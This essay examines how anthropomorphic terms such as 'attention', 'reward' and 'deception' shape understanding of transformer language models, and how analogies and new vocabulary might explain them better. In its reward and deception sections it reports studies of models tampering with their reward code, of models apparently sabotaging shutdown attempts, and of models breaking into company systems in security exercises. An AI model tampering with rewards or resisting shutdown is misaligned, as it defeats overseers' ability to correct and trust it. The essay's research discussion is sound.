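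They then tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help with such a text, but the heads still found the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. This is strong evidence that the heads follow the procedure rather than rely on a list of common phrases.

One detail of the discovery involved some luck. Elhage and colleagues later found that a bug in the software that measured the connections had filtered out most kinds and responded strongly to the kind that induction heads use. With the bug fixed, that connection was still important, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that covers the last several tokens.

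The case also helps settle when attention weights are misleading. At the second "Ada", the induction head's weights correctly show that the prediction comes from "Byron". But they don't show that the first "Ada" is what made "Byron" match, because that information came through another head.

It is unclear how much the metaphor helped. The derivation depends only on the fact that layers add their outputs, so it would work equally well if the stream had an arbitrary name like G0034. Elhage and colleagues also say that readers who explore the attention patterns may guess what induction heads do without any algebra.

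But the pseudonymous researcher Nostalgebraist pictured the same sum, the residual stream, as a prediction that the layers gradually refine. This picture suggests a different experiment, called the logit lens, which applies the network's final matrix at earlier layers to see what the model would have predicted there. Elhage and colleagues instead multiplied out the connections between parts. The equation permits both methods, so the pictures plausibly influenced which one each researcher tried. The evidence for this is the researchers' own account, written afterwards, and nobody can rerun the discovery without the metaphor.

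### Does a model want its reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score a reward. In the simplest version of the method, the update is:

> change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes this output more likely

If one answer gets a reward of 1 and another gets 0, the update makes the first answer more likely and does nothing about the second. The reward is a multiplier in the training program, and the model doesn't have to receive it as input or represent it.

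In everyday life, however, a reward is something its recipient wants. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this leads people to expect trained models to pursue reward for its own sake, and perhaps to seize control of whatever produces it. Turner proposed instead that reward shapes a model's habits. A model rewarded for solving mazes might learn to head for exits, or to turn left, without pursuing the score. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner applied McDermott's warning to "reward" and similar terms in AI safety, and recommended more neutral ones such as "reinforcement".

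Turner is right that the equation doesn't imply a desire for reward, but it doesn't rule one out. A model can get high scores by predicting what the scoring program will favour and then doing it, so training may make that strategy more likely. Some systems are also designed to pursue predicted reward. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and video games, learns to predict rewards and uses the predictions to plan its moves.

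Experiments with language models fit more than one view. In a 2024 study, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that they could cheat at, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. They reported that a model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. This shows that models trained on tasks that allow milder cheating can occasionally go on to tamper with their reward. But Turner could reply that training had reinforced a habit of cheating, which isn't the same as wanting high reward.

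The belief could also come from textbooks, which define the goal of a reinforcement learning agent as getting as much reward as possible in total. A student who read "reinforcement" instead of "reward" in that definition would still learn that the agent's goal is to maximize it. Turner offers an argument about how researchers went wrong and some first-hand experience of the field, but does not compare people who learned the subject with different words.

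### How much evidence does "deception" need?

The newest dispute is about research on whether models deceive, scheme or try to preserve themselves. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) calls this "anthropomorphic misalignment research", argues that its conclusions often go further than its experiments, and calls for stronger evidence. The paper separates three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim describes what a model does under stated conditions. A functional claim describes the resulting harm, such as people ending up with false beliefs. A causal claim explains why the model does it, and requires evidence from an intervention. Readers often take "the model deceived the user" as a causal claim about intent when the experiment supports only a behavioural one.

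Gupta and colleagues' examples show that the problem is real. One team reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which sounds like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also tested two probes, simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The probes often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic or translating someone else's deceptive line.

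They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. When they scored the same answers with different automated judges and cutoffs, the rate of misaligned answers varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. Training a model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics produced a rate of 5.88%. Researchers who report a rate of 6% therefore need to show that their bad examples had an effect that harmless ones would not.

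These are good reasons to distrust some results, but they don't show that the human terms caused the errors. Small datasets and missing controls can also spoil research that doesn't use human terms, and Gupta and colleagues cite a review of language model benchmarks that found similar weaknesses in other areas.

They concede that "intuitive framing helps researchers identify what to look for in the first place". Their own suggested definitions of deception illustrate this. One is that researchers might define it as systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate, but an honestly mistaken model could do that too. The other, false statements that increase reward when the model has access to the correct information, excludes most honest mistakes. We can see that the second definition is better by comparing both with the everyday idea of deception.

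They also discuss the objection that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further study, as long as nobody describes it as settled. That seems right, and it means a researcher can take a possible case of deception seriously before knowing whether "deception" is the right word.

### Does ambiguity serve hype?

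LaCroix and colleagues argue that terms with both a technical and an everyday sense persist partly because they are profitable. They call relying on this double meaning "glosslighting".

LaCroix and colleagues' best example is the paper that popularized chain-of-thought prompting. In its text, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is actually reasoning, but in its title they write that the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues also describe how John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and money for a summer workshop.

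According to LaCroix and colleagues, such words help researchers publish, companies sell products and journalists write headlines, and they make investors fear missing out. These incentives are plausible, and the history of the name is one case that supports them. But LaCroix and colleagues don't measure whether papers or companies with more human wording get more money or attention. The closest evidence comes from Inie and colleagues' product pitches, where anthropomorphic wording made almost no difference to readers' trust. Those readers were not investors, who may respond differently.

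Plain descriptions can mislead too. LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats, and write that the only new thing is the rebranding of old designs. The loop is simple, but models running in such loops broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, which someone who had heard only about the loop would hardly have expected. A speaker can also call a model "just a loop" to suggest that it can't do much, and then insist that the phrase referred only to the architecture.

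### What researchers believe about understanding and experience

Surveys give some idea of what researchers believe after years of working with these words. In 2022, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues asked 480 people in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed since.

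Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public in 2024. They asked how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates:

| Median estimate | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

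So the typical researcher thought that such systems almost certainly did not exist yet, but probably would by the end of the century. Networks with "neurons" and "attention" had already existed for years, so these researchers don't seem to have taken the words literally.

Neither survey recorded which metaphors people used or had learned from, so neither can show that metaphors caused their beliefs. The histories of "attention", "channel" and "reward" can't show it either. The even split over understanding counts against the idea that vocabulary alone determines these beliefs, because researchers in language processing share most of their technical vocabulary, yet half of them thought a text-trained model could understand language and half did not. The vocabulary could still have shifted both groups' beliefs in the same direction, but only a comparison with researchers who had learned different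 words would reveal that.

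## How can transformer internals be explained with less misunderstanding?

Researchers can go back to the equations when a word misleads them, but most people have only the explanation. In May 2023, a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it had, and the teacher failed several seniors, who then could not graduate. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) blames the mistake on imagining ChatGPT as a being that knows what it has done. The teacher didn't need to understand attention, but did need to know that ChatGPT had no access to what it had written for other people. A good explanation should help readers draw the right conclusions about cases it doesn't mention.

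### Saying where an analogy stops

Science teachers have worked for decades on how to use analogies without misleading students. A guide from CSUN, a university in California, lists the six steps of Teaching-With-Analogies, a method that the psychologist Shawn Glynn published in 1991. The teacher introduces the target, reviews the source, identifies the relevant features of both, maps the similarities, points out where the analogy fails, and only then draws conclusions.

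A teacher could compare the residual stream to a whiteboard that each layer writes on and later layers can read. The teacher could then explain that, unlike someone at a whiteboard, a layer can't erase and can only add. Students can then conclude that an early layer's contribution stays available unless a later layer adds its negative.

USC's *Teaching with Analogies* reports that the method increased learning and interest in formal experiments and classroom studies. But those gains come from using analogies as a whole, so they don't show how much the warning about limits contributes. Teachers can also overlook the limits. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined analogies that 75 graduate teaching assistants designed during a course that taught a step-by-step tool. Most used the tool systematically, but some still left human-like reasoning in their analogies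 without commenting on it.

There is clearer evidence that learners need help to use an analogy at all. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes a 1980 experiment in which students had to destroy a tumour with rays. A strong ray would kill healthy tissue, and a weak one would leave the tumour intact. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, which about 10% of students worked out unaided. Other students first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads. About 40% of them found the solution, and roughly another 30% found it after the experimenters hinted that the story might help, so they evidently remembered the story but hadn't used it.

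Analogies don't help everyone equally. Gray and Holyoak cite several studies in which analogies most helped people who already knew a lot, and some in which they may have harmed weaker students. But comparing the El Niño weather pattern to air escaping from a balloon helped people with poor spatial skills. An analogy has to draw on something the particular reader already knows, so "query" and "key" are little use to someone who has never worked with a database.

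The benefit of an analogy also depends on what researchers test. In four experiments, Donnelly and McDaniel's *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* found that literal explanations worked better for questions about basic details, while analogies worked better for questions that required an inference. An analogical explanation of attention could therefore seem to fail if researchers test only whether readers remember its terms.

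### Using one analogy to correct another

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, doubt that warning people about an analogy's limits is enough. They report that medical students often kept only the simple core of an analogy, even when teachers and textbooks had stressed where it fails. For example, students who learn about blood flow by comparing blood vessels to household pipes know that vessels stretch and pipes don't, but they still misunderstand how stretching and the heartbeat affect the flow.

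A warning that a model doesn't literally pay attention could fail in the same way. Readers might agree that the model isn't conscious and still conclude that a large attention weight means a word is important.

Spiro and colleagues also describe how technical terms can mislead when they have an everyday meaning. In medicine, the "compliance" of a blood vessel is its stretchiness, but some students thought of vessels as willing to follow orders from the nervous system.

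Their remedy is to add a second analogy that corrects the error caused by the first. Teachers often compare a muscle fibre to a rowing crew, which shows many tiny arms pulling. But the comparison wrongly suggests that the arms all pull in time, and it doesn't show how far the fibre can shorten or stretch. A turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together, shows the limit to shortening. Finger cuffs, woven tubes that tighten when someone pulls on them, show the limit to stretching. Students need to keep all three analogies, because only the rowing crew shows the arms pulling.

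Spiro and colleagues had not completed formal tests of their method for combining analogies. They also did not compare students who were warned with students who weren't, so their claim that warnings fail is plausible but unproven.

Someone could build a similar set for attention:

- A database lookup shows that matching and content are separate, but it suggests that a search can find nothing.
- Estimating a flat's rent from the rents of similar flats always gives an answer, but it suggests that a token draws most on tokens like itself.
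- A matchmaker can pair people who differ, but people who use a matchmaker want something, and tokens don't.

Using a set of comparisons takes much more space than using one, and readers have to remember which part of each to keep. A set could suit a course but would probably be too much for a newspaper article. Nobody seems to have tested such a set on people learning about transformers.

### New words for the parts

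Another approach is to replace the misleading terms. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) renames attention weights "influence weights" and attention heads "relations", and labels the query, key and value matrices A, B and C. These names give readers no reason to think that the model contains a database or that engineers gave each head a job. But the explanation takes 19 pages and requires knowledge of vectors and matrices, and readers must still learn the usual terms to understand other writing on the subject.

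The new words have problems too. Breeden still writes about what one position "offers" and what another is "receptive to". "Influence weight" is misleading for attention sinks such as the start-of-text marker, which have large influence weights but hardly any influence. Neutral names also don't prevent mistakes about what models can do. Breeden concludes that models match patterns and can't reason abstractly, which doesn't follow from the formula and fits badly with GPT-6 Astra's physics results. The paper reports no test of the new words on readers.

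Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want to change everyday language too. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and calling it "good for" a task instead of "good at" it. For example, "ChatGPT helps the students" would become a sentence about students using ChatGPT. This keeps attention on the people responsible, but they admit that it may feel awkward and that technical descriptions mean little to the average user.

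Their wording also works badly for behaviour that nobody intended, such as a model breaking into a real company during a security exercise. Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" fits this case better. It describes a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy but has no human-like motives. Inie and Bender's own earlier experiment found that plainer wording made almost no difference to trust.

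### "Mirage" for "hallucination"

According to a podcast by information labs, the educators Anna Mills and Nate Angell propose replacing "AI hallucination" with "AI mirage", which they chose from more than 80 alternatives. A mirage fools the person who sees it, so the word doesn't imply that the model has experiences. It is also as short as the old term.

A mirage usually disappears when someone gets closer, but an invented court case can look just as convincing on a second reading. Calling the error a "mirage" could also make it seem like the user's fault.

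The bigger problem is that researchers already use "mirage" for other things. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "factual mirage" for one type of hallucination. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses the word for cases in which a model describes an image that nobody gave it, and contrasts this with hallucination. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) later adopted that meaning.

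"Hallucination" isn't precise either. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions that range from nonsensical text to any response that isn't factual. Changing the name won't settle which errors it covers, and there seems to be no experiment on whether "mirage" helps people understand them better. Leon Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* (2026) notes that the industry still uses "hallucination".

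### New pictures, interfaces and distinctions

A Cambridge project began with the complaint that "reasoning" overstates what language models do, while "autocomplete" understates it. Copestake (2025), in *Exploring figurative language to improve public understanding of LLM-based systems*, asked whether some kinds of anthropomorphism might be useful. Later that year, *Exploring novel figurative language to conceptualise Large Language Models* (2025) suggested presenting the models as part of the history of natural language processing, the field they came from, rather than in the language of AI. This avoids implying that the models are intelligent or dismissing them with the word "just". But few people outside the field know that history, so it would need explaining too. The project's summary does not mention any testing.

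Metaphors can also be part of a product's design. In *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, Desai, Chin and colleagues (2025) built a voice assistant whose role changed with the task. Earlier research had found that people think of voice assistants as a butler when giving commands, a librarian when asking for information and a companion when chatting. In a study with 91 people, participants found the changing assistant more likeable and enjoyable than one with a fixed role, and were more willing to adopt it. Most of these proposals have been tested less, but the study measured people's reactions, not their understanding. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant role gives users stable expectations, which a changing one could disrupt.

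So and colleagues would accept a less smooth interface if it made users think about what they are using. One of their examples is a parrot-shaped device that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that its words are imitation. The device would probably discourage people from treating the system as a friend, but it could also lead them to underrate the system. So and colleagues present their ideas as a provocation for designers and report no experiment.

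Lin keeps the existing words and corrects six misconceptions with four distinctions: between training and the finished product, between everything a model might write and one particular output, between three kinds of memory, and between doing a task and being an agent. Lin also pairs each misconception with a question. For the belief that a chatbot remembers everything about a user, or nothing, the question is where the product stores information and how it reuses it.

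One of Lin's examples shows why the model and its use need separate descriptions. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher at diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. In a later trial, doctors and AI first made separate assessments, which the AI then combined. These doctors scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

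Lin's approach corrects both people who overrate models and people who underrate them, and it leads to questions they can investigate. But it requires several pages and terms such as "parametric memory", and it explains almost nothing about attention or neurons. Lin has no data on whether it improves anyone's understanding.

### Rewriting an explanation of attention

A typical short explanation of attention might read:

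> When a language model reads a sentence, each word looks at all the other words and decides which ones matter. The model then focuses on those words and ignores the rest, which is how it understands the sentence.

These two sentences imply at least six claims:

| Implied claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some words affect a given word more than others do | True | Their weights differ. |
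| Each word draws on all the others | False | It draws only on itself and earlier words. |
| Something decides which words matter | False | The weights come from multiplication and softmax, with no step that resembles a choice. |
| The words with large weights are the ones that matter | Unclear | This is true of some heads, but a large weight can fall on a token that adds almost nothing. |
| The model ignores the rest | False | Every available word gets some weight, however small. |
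| This is how the model understands | Unclear | Other parts of the network contribute too, and the formula doesn't show what the whole model understands. |

A better version could keep the comparison and state where it breaks down:

For each word, an attention operation averages information from that word and the words before it, giving more weight to those that score as better matches. This is like paying more attention to some words than to others, except that the weights always add up to 100%, even when none of the words is a good match.

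The new version has 54 words instead of 38. The limit it gives for the metaphor applies to standard softmax, so a model with a built-in option to attend to no token, such as GPT-OSS, would need a different one.

Neither version states the answers to these three questions, so they would reveal more than asking readers whether the explanation was clear:

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
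|---|---|---|
| All five words in "The keys to the cabinet" match equally badly. What does the operation return for "cabinet"? | An even mixture of information from all five | "Nothing" suggests that the reader is picturing a search or a person losing interest. |
| Word A gets 90% of the weight and supplies the number 0. Word B gets 10% and supplies 50. Which word accounts for the result? | B, because the result is 5 and A adds nothing to it | "A" suggests that the reader takes weight for importance. |
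| Does the explanation show whether a model can solve a new physics problem, or whether it wants to? | Neither | "It can't, because it only averages" underrates the model. "It wants to, because it pays attention" treats it as an agent. |

Readers should also explain their answers, because they could guess the second or third correctly.

### Is precise wording worth the trouble?

Metaphors are unavoidable. "Weight", "layer" and "network" all began as comparisons, and Breeden set out to avoid misleading metaphors but still described positions as "offering" things. But an explanation can contain metaphors without misleading people. Precise wording might drive readers away, but the rewritten version still compares the operation to paying attention, and it blocks one of the wrong conclusions readers might draw from that comparison.

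The second point is partly correct, since the rewritten version is longer and harder to read. But experiments have found little or no effect from replacing phrases like "the model answers" with literal ones, so writers can keep most natural verbs and use the space this saves to correct false claims.

How precise an explanation should be also depends on what readers will do with it. A student who plans to read research papers will need the formula, and may as well learn "query" and "key" with it. The teacher in Texas needed only one literal sentence about what ChatGPT could access, which would have been easier to understand than any metaphor.
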